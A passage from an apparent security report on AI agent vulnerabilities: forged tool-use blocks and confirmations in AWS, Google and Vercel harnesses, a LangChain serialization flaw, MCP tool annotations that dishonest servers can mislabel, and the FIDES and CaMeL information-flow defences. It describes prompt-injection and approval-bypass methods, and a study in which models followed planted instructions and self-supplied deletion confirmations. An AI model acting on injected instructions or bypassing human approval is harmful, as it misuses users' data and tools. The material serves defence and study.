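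LangChain's saving functions did not escape dictionaries that contained the reserved key, according to MITRE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025), the official record of CVE-2025-68664. When LangChain reloaded a user's dictionary that contained this key, it treated the dictionary as one of its own objects.

OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which contains the full advisory, describes two consequences. A false object could make LangChain fetch secrets from environment variables, where many programs keep passwords and access keys, because the reloading function fetched them by default. It could also make LangChain create other kinds of objects, some of which contact a network or open files when created. An existing check limited those objects to LangChain's approved packages.

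Reloading data that an application saved itself can be unsafe, even though a developer might reasonably trust it, because an outsider may have influenced part of its contents. According to the advisory, the most common route for an attack is through the extra fields in a model's reply, including metadata about the response. Prompt injection can control what these fields contain, and some of LangChain's streaming features save and reload them automatically. The advisory also lists message histories, caches and document stores among the affected uses.

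Cyata's researcher started with the reloading code, where such faults normally occur, and took a long time to find that the saving code was missing a step. By Cyata's account, the step had been missing for two and a half years. Cyata reported the flaw on 4 December 2025, and LangChain acknowledged the report the next day. The public record followed on 23 December, with fixes in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. LangChain paid a bounty of $4,000; its previous highest was $125.

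The repaired functions wrap any plain dictionary that contains the reserved key, so it comes back as plain data. Software that runs language models treats imitated role tags similarly.

Escaping protects only data that passes through LangChain's own saving functions, so it can't help an application that reloads a file somebody else wrote. LangChain therefore made the reloading functions stricter too. They now create only the kinds of object on a permitted list, and they don't fetch secrets from environment variables unless the developer asks them to. By default, they also block a type of template that can run code. These changes broke some existing applications, but they limit the damage from a false object that escaping has not stopped.

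LangChain's JavaScript version had the same flaw. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-68665* describes a saving function that failed to escape the reserved key in free-form data.

### AWS: a tool request that the model had not made

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is AWS's service for running agents, and its "harness" manages an agent's loop. The harness sends the conversation and a list of tools to a model. To call a tool, the model returns a record called a tool-use block, which names the tool and its inputs. The harness runs the tool and sends the result back to the model.

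Callers send messages to the harness through an interface named InvokeHarness. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), a bulletin of 4 August, the harness could run a tool without involving the model if the most recent message in a request contained a tool-use block. A caller could therefore supply a record that should have come only from the model, and the harness would act on it.

A loop may have a good reason to run a tool without calling the model first. *CoreBreak*, an analysis of the AWS, Google and Vercel faults on the technical blog trackr.live, describes such a shortcut in Strands, the open-source toolkit underneath the harness. If an agent stops just after the model has requested a tool, the last message contains that request, and the shortcut lets the agent resume from there. The shortcut is sound as long as the framework itself wrote every message.

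According to AWS's bulletin, the impact was limited because the caller had to be an authenticated user and could run only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness.

Those limits still allow harm, because permission to talk to an agent is much narrower than permission to use its tools freely. Suppose a company's expenses assistant has a tool that approves claims, and its system prompt tells the model to approve only claims under £100. Employees are allowed to ask the assistant for approval. If the harness runs a tool-use block that an employee wrote, the tool can approve a larger claim without the model ever applying the £100 rule, unless the company also built that rule into the tool.

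AWS repaired the fault on its own servers by 31 July 2026, so customers had nothing to install. The servers now reject a caller's tool-use block if it is in the final message of a request, before the request reaches the loop. The check covers only the final message because some callers legitimately send such blocks. As trackr.live explains, a customer's own program may run a tool for the agent and send back the result. Its request then contains the model's original tool-use block followed by the result, so the block is not in the final message.

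The fix doesn't cover customers who build their own agents with Strands or run them on AgentCore Runtime, a more basic service. According to AWS's Runtime documentation, as quoted by trackr.live, the service "provides no server-side protection" against such blocks from callers, and Strands' guidance describes an agent's message history as trusted input. This division of work is defensible because a general toolkit can't determine which messages a developer's program received from outside, but it means developers must check the structure of incoming messages as well as the sender's identity.

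### Google: an approval without a matching request

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is an open-source framework for building agents. A developer can mark a tool as needing confirmation, for example because it spends money. When the model requests that tool, ADK pauses and asks for approval. It receives the answer as a record and continues with the tool.

ADK did not check that a confirmation matched the request for it. According to Google's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-18236 Detail* (2026), an attacker who could alter or add events in the session history, the agent's record of what has happened so far, could forge a confirmation and run unauthorised tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-18236* (2026) is titled "Continuation Forgery" because a confirmation makes a paused agent continue.

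The description lists three comparisons that ADK failed to make:

- whether the tool was one of those registered to the agent that would run it
- whether the tool needed confirmation at all
- whether the values in the confirmation matched those in the original tool call.

To see what each comparison adds, suppose an accounts agent has one tool that looks up invoices without confirmation and another that needs confirmation to pay them. The model has called the payment tool for invoice 118, for £400, and ADK is waiting for a response to its confirmation request.

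| Confirmation received | Agent has the tool? | Tool needs confirmation? | Values match the call? | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay invoice 118, £400 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Run |
| Pay invoice 118, £4,000 | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Look up invoice 118 | Yes | No | No such call | Refuse |
| Delete a user account | No | Not applicable | No such call | Refuse |

Refusing a confirmation for a harmless tool, such as the invoice search, makes sense because ADK has no reason to request approval for a tool that doesn't need it. Such a confirmation can't be the answer to a real request, which suggests that something other than the normal process produced the record.

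Comparing the values matters most to the person who approves. They saw a request for £400 and agreed to it. If the software keeps only the "yes" and takes the amount from somewhere else, their decision no longer controls the payment.

Many organisations also keep approvals as evidence that a person authorised each important action. trackr.live points out that, before the repair, an approval record could not by itself prove that the approved tool and values were the ones used. This doesn't mean anyone forged the older records, but an auditor who relies on them would need other evidence of what ran, such as logs from the tool or the payment system.

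Google made the repair in version 2.5.0, which it released on 16 July 2026, 13 days before the public record appeared. Matching an approval to the original call works only if the software has a reliable copy of that call, so developers also need to control who can write to the session history. (A later section describes experiments with signed approvals.)

### Vercel: permission inferred from a command line

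Vercel, a web-hosting company, publishes a toolkit called the AI SDK. Two of its packages, called harnesses, let an application control a coding agent, either OpenAI's Codex or the open-source OpenCode. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can run unfamiliar code without endangering the rest of the system. The application can also give the agent tools that run outside the sandbox, on the host, such as ones that look up a password or publish a new version of a website.

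A relay decides which requests from the sandbox to pass to those tools. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-64650 Detail* and *CVE-2026-64651 Detail*, the relay would accept a request from any process whose command line contained the path of an approved helper script. A command line is the text that starts a program, and it normally includes the program's name and the files it should use. The path is weak evidence of a process's identity, because a text editor used to read the script would also have it in its command line.

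Untrusted code in the sandbox could therefore use the host's tools without a request from the model. This required a Linux system, an active session with at least one host tool, and untrusted code already running in the sandbox. The last condition is fairly easy to meet, because coding agents routinely install packages and run build scripts that strangers wrote. NVD's descriptions list both as possible sources of such code.

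Unlike the other records in this section, the command line was not designed by any framework to describe authority, but Vercel's relay used it as a label. The sandbox exists because the code inside may be hostile, so a property of a process running there was a poor basis for granting access outside the sandbox.

Vercel removed this method of authorization. The relay now accepts a request only with an authorization tied to an event in which the model called the tool. The authorization must match the tool's name and input exactly, so permission to read one setting can't be used to read another. It expires quickly and works only once, which prevents a program from repeating an old request. Vercel advised users who couldn't update immediately to keep untrusted code away from the harness or to offer it only tools that do nothing sensitive.

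The repairs are in version 1.0.29 of the Codex package and 1.0.28 of the OpenCode package. trackr.live dates both to 10 July 2026, ten days before the public records. The description in the Codex fault's record wrongly names the OpenCode package, although the official title, given in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64650* (2026), refers to the Codex harness. A company relying on that description could conclude that its Codex software was unaffected.

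### Preconditions, scores and repairs

| Product | Accepted as proof of origin | What an attacker needed | Severity score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Reserved key in saved data | Influence over data that LangChain saved and reloaded | 9.3 (CVSS 3.1) | Escape the key |
| AWS AgentCore harness | Tool-use block in the final message | Authenticated access to a harness with tools | 8.6 (CVSS 4.0), 8.1 (CVSS 3.1) | Reject the block |
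| Google ADK | Confirmation record | Ability to alter or add events in the session history | 9.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Match it to the original call |
| Vercel harnesses | Path in a command line | Linux, an active session with host tools, and untrusted code in the sandbox | 6.3 (CVSS 4.0) | Bind each request to a model event |

CVSS is a standard method for scoring the severity of software faults from 0 to 10. Its versions calculate the score differently, so the 9.3 for LangChain in GitLab's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) is not equivalent to the 9.3 for Google's ADK. The AWS fault has a score under both versions, 8.6 in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026) and 8.1 in CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-18830* (2026). Google's score also reflects the existence of a proof of concept, while Vercel's excludes the availability of attack code. NVD had not added its own assessment of the Google or Vercel faults.

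The components of a score can be more useful than the total. Google rated its fault as needing no privileges, but whether outsiders can reach the session history depends on how the developer built the application. If only a company's own server can write to the history, 9.3 is probably much too high for that company. Vercel's lower score of 6.3 reflects a need for local access and a small effect on the harness itself, but also a high impact on other systems. That score may be too low for a company whose host tools can change a live website.

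Researchers Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented the AWS, Google and Vercel faults together under the name CoreBreak. Straiker, an AI security company, lists their talk at the Black Hat USA conference on 5 August 2026, the day after AWS published its bulletin and credited them. The LangChain fault was a separate, earlier discovery.

trackr.live argues that the CoreBreak faults come down to one missing check, since none of the products made sure that a tool request came from the model before running it. That is a fair summary of the AWS and Vercel faults. In Google's case it leaves out the person, whose approval ADK also failed to tie to a particular request. trackr.live found nothing on the public record to suggest that anyone had used the CoreBreak faults in a real attack. For LangChain, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's entry in MITRE's record notes a proof of concept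 but no active exploitation.

### Why guardrails on the model call had nothing to inspect

Many guardrails, including Bedrock Guardrails with its input tags, inspect the prompt and response of a model call. In the AWS and Vercel faults, the tool ran without a model call, so these guardrails had nothing to inspect.

The model's own training was also irrelevant. Suppose a company tests its agent with 1,000 harmful requests. The model refuses 990 of them and a filter catches nine of the remaining ten, so one succeeds. The test is a fair measure of requests that pass through the model, but it doesn't cover requests that go straight to the tool runner. For those requests, *s* is 1 in the miss-rate formula from the first section.

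Google's confirmation step was a different kind of guardrail because it relied on a person to inspect the request. A forged confirmation could replace that person's decision even if they had never seen a request or had seen one with different values, so asking approvers to read more carefully would not have helped.

LangChain's fault could occur without skipping the model, and in the common case the model produced a reply that a filter could have read. But a filter for hate speech or personal information isn't designed to flag a dictionary with an unusual key, which is harmless as text. The dictionary became a LangChain object only when it was reloaded, which could happen well after the filter had finished. A filter that reads only the text of an answer would also miss the extra fields attached to it.

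Checks inside or next to the tools would still have worked in many of these cases. For example, an approval tool with a built-in £100 limit enforces it no matter who calls the tool. Giving each agent as few tools as possible also helps, as implied by AWS's bulletin, which describes the impact as limited to the tools on a given harness. These controls resemble ServiceNow's role masks.

### Choosing between the repairs

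The right repair depends on whether outsiders have a legitimate reason to supply the record. Callers of the AWS harness had no legitimate reason to end a request with a tool-use block, so AWS could reject those requests, a fix that is easy to test and hard to get wrong. LangChain could not reject every dictionary with the reserved key, because an application may need to store whatever its users provide. Escaping lets LangChain keep the data while removing the key's special meaning.

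Neither method suits an approval, which must come from outside the agent and have an effect. Google's software must accept the record and then compare it with what the agent asked for. Vercel's relay has a similar task because some requests from the sandbox are genuine. Its one-time authorization is the most demanding of the four repairs because it ties each request to a specific event and can't be reused.

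Even this binding shows only that the model requested the tool. If a hidden instruction on a web page causes the model to request a harmful action, the request still comes from the model, so the relay will accept it. The repairs ensure that tool requests reach the guardrails on the model call, but companies still need those guardrails to check whether the requests are harmful.

### Looking for tool runs without a model request

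A company can also search its logs for tools that ran without a request from the model. trackr.live recommends looking for each tool run with no suitable model call earlier in the same turn. The order matters because an agent normally calls the model again after a tool returns its result. A search that checks only whether a turn contains both a model call and a tool run would therefore miss an unauthorised run.

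Linking every tool run to the model response that requested it is more reliable than looking for one model call at the start of a turn. In a long task, the model might properly request a search at 10:00, and a payment might run at 10:05 without any request. A check that compares only the earliest model call with the earliest tool run would pass the whole turn. Tool runs can be linked to model responses only if the software records which response requested each run.

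If the logging system drops some model calls to save space, legitimate tool runs will look unauthorised. If the search uses the wrong name for tool events, it will return nothing every day, just as it would for a system with no problems. trackr.live therefore advises companies to test the search on a log known to contain a tool run before they treat an empty result as evidence.

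## Model Context Protocol: tools that describe their own risk

Even when a tool request really comes from the model, an application has to decide whether to run the tool immediately or ask the user first. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it can base that decision on metadata labels that the tool's supplier wrote.

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A calendar company can publish one MCP server, and any assistant that supports the protocol can use its tools. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) puts downloads of the main MCP toolkits at close to half a billion a month.

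The client, which is the application the user works in, requests a list of tools from each server. Each entry has the tool's name and input format, and may include annotations that describe how the tool behaves. The client gives the list to the model and forwards the model's tool calls to the server, so it can read a tool's annotations before forwarding a call.

### The four hints

MCP has had four risk annotations since March 2025. Each is either true or false, and a server may leave any of them out.

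| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if omitted | What a client might do when it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same inputs is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
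| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

A client that follows MCP's worst-case defaults treats an unlabelled tool as one that changes things, perhaps destructively, and reaches outside the system. A missing label should therefore cause an unnecessary prompt rather than a missed one. Copilot's sensitivity rule has the opposite default, since documents without a label stay available to Copilot.

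The Model Context Protocol specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. According to the documentation for the Java toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server. Each client has to decide which servers to trust. Most treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it, according to a March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog.

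### From a hint to a prompt in Codex CLI

Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's coding agent, always asks for approval before using a tool annotated as destructive, even if the tool is also annotated as read-only, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the rest of the default rule in the source code in *When Neither Side Confirms*. Codex skips the prompt if a tool's annotations describe it as read-only and not destructive, or as non-destructive and closed-world, meaning it doesn't reach external systems.

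Codex also has a stricter "writes" mode. According to *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), it skips the prompt only if a tool is marked read-only and is not marked destructive. The table applies both rules to invented tools.

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world | Default rule | Writes mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search notes | True | False | False | Skip | Skip |
| Fetch a web page | True | False | True | Skip | Skip |
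| Add a note | False | False | False | Skip | Ask |
| Publish a note online | False | False | True | Ask | Ask |
| Delete a note | False | True | False | Ask | Ask |
| Unlabelled tool | – | – | – | Ask | Ask |

Suppose a user asks Codex to tidy up old notes and the model requests the deletion tool. Codex finds the destructive annotation and shows the user a dialog. When Yao and colleagues tried this with a test server and cancelled the dialog, the server never received the call. When they ran Codex without an interactive user, it refused the call because nobody could approve it.

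If the server instead labelled its deletion tool as read-only and non-destructive, Codex would run it without asking. *The Writes Mode Permission Primitive* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that writes mode does not verify the server's labels, and recommends adding a list of approved servers, an automatic reviewer and a sandbox.

Of these additions, the list of approved servers is the main protection against a remote server that deletes records through a tool falsely labeled read-only. The reviewer is a second agent that can approve actions in the user's place, but OpenAI says it evaluates only actions that already need approval. A false read-only label would therefore bypass both the reviewer and the user. The sandbox restricts the commands that Codex runs on the user's computer, but a remote server deletes records on its own machines.

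### The dispute over untrusted hints

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, questioned the annotations while reviewing the original proposal. He agreed that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag known to be "not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, including a tool's display title. He considered this especially important for annotations that describe how a tool operates.

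The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. A client that applies them already treats an unlabelled tool as destructive, so labelling the tool "destructive" shouldn't change the client's decision. Only values that mark a tool as lower-risk can stop the client from prompting the user, and a dishonest server would choose those values.

As a compromise, MCP's maintainers called every annotation a hint, told clients to distrust hints by default and let each client decide how much weight to give them.

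Companies that run MCP at scale want more annotations. Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Cloudflare and Anthropic all have people in the protocol's Tool Annotations Interest Group. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, these companies build both clients and servers. They need annotations detailed enough to show their users where the risks are, and they need other companies' clients to act on the annotations their own servers declare.

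The case for these labels is strongest for servers a company runs itself behind its own login. The company knows who wrote the labels, so it can base policy on them. It can also combine them with other evidence, so no single label has to be perfectly reliable. Developers of autonomous agents are less interested, because they think confirmation prompts slow agents down and they rely on sandboxes. One maintainer, Jonathan Hefner, objected to an early draft of new annotations because it wasn't clear what a client would do differently with them.

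Hosmer and the companies are mostly talking about different servers, so both can be right. A client that trusts every installed server is a problem, because it treats a stranger's server the way the companies want their own servers treated.

### Few clients read the labels

Yao and colleagues examined 41 popular open-source clients and toolkits for building them. By default, 32 have no approval step for an ordinary MCP tool call. Seven require approval for ordinary calls, though one of these, the code editor VS Code, exempts tools marked read-only. One uses a language model to classify the risk, and Codex CLI uses the tool's annotations. In the other 39, marking a tool destructive made no difference.

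Some servers rely on the client to ask the user before a destructive action. A server for QGIS, a mapping program, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves". Another server asks the user before deleting a database, but it needs the client to relay the question and deletes the database anyway if the client can't. Several clients, including Cline and LibreChat, neither relay such questions by default nor ask their own, so the user isn't asked at all.

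Other servers refuse to act unless the request contains a confirmation value, which the model can fill in itself. Yao and colleagues tested this with a list of notes that contained a planted instruction to delete one more note. In one condition the planted text didn't mention the confirmation value, but the models supplied it and completed the deletion in 127 of 169 attempts, leaving the server with a record of confirmation that no person had given.

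To estimate how much the clients' defaults matter, Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. In 60.7 per cent of the pairs, nothing enforced a person's approval. That share would fall to 5.4 per cent if every application asked for approval unless a tool was annotated as read-only or non-destructive. The remaining pairs involve destructive tools that their own servers label as safe. Across all 41 clients and toolkits, counting destructive tools that the automated search had missed raised this remaining share to at least 10.6 per cent.

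These figures give a rough value for *s*, the fraction of harmful items whose label means "skip the check", in the miss-rate formula. They apply only to honest servers, because a malicious server can label all its tools as safe.

The stricter default would also produce many more prompts. Among tools that the search flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be, the share of pairs in which the user gets a prompt would rise from 32.5 to 82.6 per cent. Yao and colleagues did not measure whether anyone reads the prompts, and people may well read them less carefully when most are needless.

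Better labelling would reduce those prompts, but many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, collected the annotations of 98,291 tools from 4,838 servers and found that about 26 per cent of the tools had none. The share rises to 47.2 per cent without one publisher, which supplied 45 per cent of the tools and filled in all four fields on each one. Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so we can't tell from their census how many labels are correct.

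### Hints and contracts

The Model Context Protocol blog proposes a test for new annotations based on the difference between a hint, which informs a decision, and a contract, which enforces one. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, its proposer needs a contract, which belongs in the system that grants permissions, the network connection or the software that runs the tool.

A tool that searches a customer database may be annotated as read-only, but the annotation is a hint, and the tool can still delete records if the annotation is wrong. If the company gives the tool a database login that permits only reading, any attempt to delete will fail whatever the annotation says. The hint still lets the client skip a pointless prompt, but protecting the customer records no longer depends on it.

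The idempotent annotation shows that even an accurate hint can be incomplete. Suppose an agent asks a tool to pay an invoice, and the connection drops before the reply arrives. The client doesn't know whether the payment went through. If the tool is annotated as safe to call again, the client may retry. If that annotation is wrong and the first payment went through, the company pays twice. Payment systems can prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique code for each payment that lets the server recognise a repeated request. Trofimov and Novikov point out that MCP's annotation supplies no such key. A tool can accept one as an ordinary input, but the client then has to learn how that particular tool works.

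### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

A client can misjudge the risk even when every tool is labeled correctly, because the danger often comes from using several tools together. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can use prompt injection to make the model read the private data and send it out.

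Researchers have demonstrated such an attack with a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. An agent that can run any command is vulnerable to this attack with or without MCP. But MCP makes it easy to combine tools from several suppliers in one session, and no supplier knows what the others provide.

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to check the salary budget and then list next week's meetings. An outsider has sent a meeting invitation with a hidden instruction to email the salary figures to an outside address. One commenter on Willison's newsletter proposed that, once a session has been exposed to untrusted content like this, the client should block any action that could send data out, or ask a person first. Under a narrower version of the rule, the client asks only if the session has also read private data.

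| Step | Tool call | Capability used | Session so far | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search payroll | Private data | Private data | Run |
| 2 | Read calendar | Untrusted content | Private data, untrusted content | Run |
| 3 | Send email | Outside communication | All three | Ask |

If the employee had asked the assistant to email a colleague before it opened the calendar, the narrower rule would have allowed the email, because the session did not yet contain any text from an outsider.

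A client can't apply this rule using the four current annotations. None of them marks private data, and the open-world annotation covers both reading a web page and sending an email. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a possible "egressHint" that would mark only tools able to send data out.

With accurate labels, Codex's default rule would run the payroll search and the calendar tool silently and ask about the email. That prompt might be enough, if the employee notices the strange address. It would be much more useful if it also mentioned that the assistant had just read payroll data and a message from an outsider. As of March 2026, no MCP client displayed annotations as context in its approval prompts. (FIDES and CaMeL, the subject of the next section, track the untrusted data itself through a session.)

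### The trust and sensitivity proposal

Changes to MCP start as Specification Enhancement Proposals, or SEPs. SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, comes closest to supplying the missing labels. GitHub and OpenAI based it on gaps they found while running MCP in production.

The current annotations describe a tool, whereas SEP-1913 would also label what the tool returns. Morrow's November 2025 summary, in the discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, lists fields for sensitivity, private data, open-world content, signs of malicious activity and the source of the data. A search tool could label each result separately. Requests would also have labels, so a server could identify what kind of data the client was sending.

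The proposal also has rules for carrying labels through a session. Let *L* be the session's sensitivity level, and let *r* be the level of a new result:

new *L* = max(*L*, *r*)

Sensitivity can therefore only increase during a session. A yes-or-no label such as "private" stays on once any result has set it, and the list of sources only grows. In the payroll example, the search result would mark the session as private, and the client could then refuse to pass anything to an open-world tool. But the same restriction would still apply an hour later if the employee asked the assistant to book a restaurant in that session.

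The server would still write the labels. If the payroll server failed to mark its results as private, the client would have no privacy label to carry forward. SEP-1913 would let servers declare more, but Spahr-Summers's question about dishonest servers would remain unanswered.

kapil8811's *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK* describes a trial version in Python, with code for writing the labels, carrying them between tools and enforcing policies based on them. It also describes an example clinic server with eight labelled tools.

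### Where the proposals stand in late 2026

None of the proposed risk annotations is part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* lists SEP-1913 as a draft, along with SEP-1862, which covers checks before a tool runs, and SEP-1984, a broader set of annotations for governance and user interfaces. The protocol's current version came out on 28 July 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes none of these proposals. In late October, they were also missing from the Model Context Protocol index of accepted and final proposals.

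The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to the November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026). The roadmap's priorities include annotations that mark the intended audience and importance of a piece of content, but not the risk annotations for tools. Proposals outside the priority areas wait longer and need a stronger justification.

SEP-1913 also needs a sponsor before its next formal review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP guidelines* require that sponsor to be a working group or the Core Maintainers, who run the protocol. The Tool Annotations Interest Group can't sponsor a proposal, but it can start a working group that does. For the proposal to be in the March version, more than half of the Core Maintainers must then vote for it before a freeze in mid-January, two and a half months ahead of the release. SEP-1913 is therefore unlikely to be in that version.

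A company that runs both the server and the client can already use its own risk labels. MCP lets servers attach custom fields to a tool, and the company can program its client to act on a field such as "reads private data". Other companies' clients will ignore that field.

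## FIDES and CaMeL: provenance labels kept and enforced outside the model

An agent's software can label every piece of data, carry the labels through the session and check them before each action, so the model never has to interpret them. Researchers developed this technique, called information-flow control, for ordinary programs in the 1970s. In 2025, two designs applied it to AI agents: FIDES, from Microsoft, and CaMeL, from Google DeepMind. Both base their decisions on where text came from, so rewording the text doesn't help an attacker.

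### Two labels on every value

Each value in such a system, whether a web page, a file or a sentence the model wrote, has two labels. The integrity label records how far the value may be trusted to influence an action, and in the simplest version it is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The confidentiality label records who may receive the value. It can be a level, such as "public" or "secret", or a list of permitted readers.

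A value made from several inputs takes the lowest integrity and the strictest confidentiality among them. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper that introduced FIDES, call this operation a join. For two values with integrity levels *i*₁ and *i*₂ and reader lists *R*₁ and *R*₂:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (the lower of *i*₁ and *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂)

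If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both. Label inheritance in Microsoft 365 works similarly, but uses ranked labels instead of reader lists.

It is hard to tell which parts of its input a language model used to write a given sentence. A cautious system therefore labels everything the model writes with the join of the labels on everything it has read. For example, if the model has read 50 trusted messages and one untrusted one, its next request is labeled untrusted.

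Before each tool call, a policy compares the labels with what the tool permits. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A trusted-action policy permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the values it uses are trusted. A permitted-flow policy lets a tool send data only if every recipient is on the data's reader list. The permitted-flow policy limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, because a hijacked agent can still send data, but only to people already allowed to read it.

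### Reading a web page and then sending a file

Sam asks an assistant to look up a delivery date on a supplier's website and then email the company's price list to a colleague, Priya. Only Sam and Priya may read the price list. This simple assistant puts everything it reads into a single conversation.

| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Sam's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
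| Conversation after reading the page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Price list | Trusted | Sam, Priya |
| Conversation after reading the price list | Untrusted | Sam, Priya |

The model now requests the email tool. An email to Priya passes the permitted-flow policy but fails the trusted-action policy because the conversation contains text from the web. If a hidden instruction on the page led the model to address the email to an outsider, the request would fail both policies.

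A company that requires both policies would block both emails. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser rule for tools that send data, requiring them to satisfy only one of the two policies. This rule allows Priya's email but still blocks the outsider's. It also lets Sam deliberately send the price list to a customer, as long as the conversation is still trusted.

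The order of the steps matters too. If the assistant had emailed Priya before opening the website, the request would have satisfied both policies. The restriction applies after the assistant opens any outside page, even a harmless one, because the labels don't describe the page's contents.

### FIDES: hiding untrusted text in variables

FIDES avoids much of this restriction by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation.

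1. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the label of each field with the label of the conversation. If a field's label is more restrictive, FIDES stores the field in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
2. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing what is in it. FIDES fills in the content, with its original labels, just before the call.
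3. If the task requires information from the hidden text, the planning model can send a question and the variable to a quarantined model, which has no tools. FIDES puts the answer in a new variable with the combined labels.
4. If the planning model has to see the content before it can choose its next step, it can inspect the variable. The conversation then takes on the variable's labels, and the policy may refuse later actions.

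In Sam's task, FIDES stores the web page in a variable, and the quarantined model extracts the delivery date. The planning model never reads the page, so the conversation stays trusted and the email to Priya satisfies both policies.

A malicious page can still fool the quarantined model into returning wrong data, such as an incorrect date, which FIDES would pass on, labeled as untrusted. The separation protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the data is accurate. For the most sensitive inputs, such as the recipient of a payment, a company can require the value itself to be trusted.

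FIDES can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. Suppose a user asks the assistant to create a calendar event if any recent email requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no. An attacker who controls an email could change that answer but couldn't fit a new instruction into it. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text.

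### CaMeL: turning the request into a program

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues describe in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), extends a design that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In that design, a planning model controls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the CaMeL paper found in the earlier design. In the example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document Bob requested, and the meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's address. The planning model can set the steps in advance, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, the assistant can follow the right steps and still send the document to the wrong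 person.

CaMeL therefore tracks the data as well as the steps.

1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A purpose-built interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from.
3. When the program needs something from a document or email, it calls the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address.
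4. The interpreter attaches tags to each value to record its source and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although they differ from Hardy's capabilities, which grant access to a file.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the policy. Bob's address came from the notes, so the email goes out automatically only if the address is one that the user's policies already trust. Otherwise the system can ask the user.

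According to Kolluri and colleagues, a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES lets the planning model read a result but restricts it more tightly afterwards. This difference matters for a request such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", which can't be planned without reading the list.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace from the section on role tags. They used 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four settings, and compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts all tool results into the conversation. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. The attack counts leave out cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

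| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policy | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no policy | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with policy | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The policy stopped every attack in both agents, so hiding text in variables mainly helps an agent complete more tasks under the policy. Without the policy, FIDES let 21 attacks through, because the planning model could still open a variable and act on what it read.

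Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it. No attack could therefore arrive under a trusted label, which makes the zeros less surprising. The test is good evidence that FIDES enforces its labels correctly, but it doesn't measure how often a real organisation would label its data correctly.

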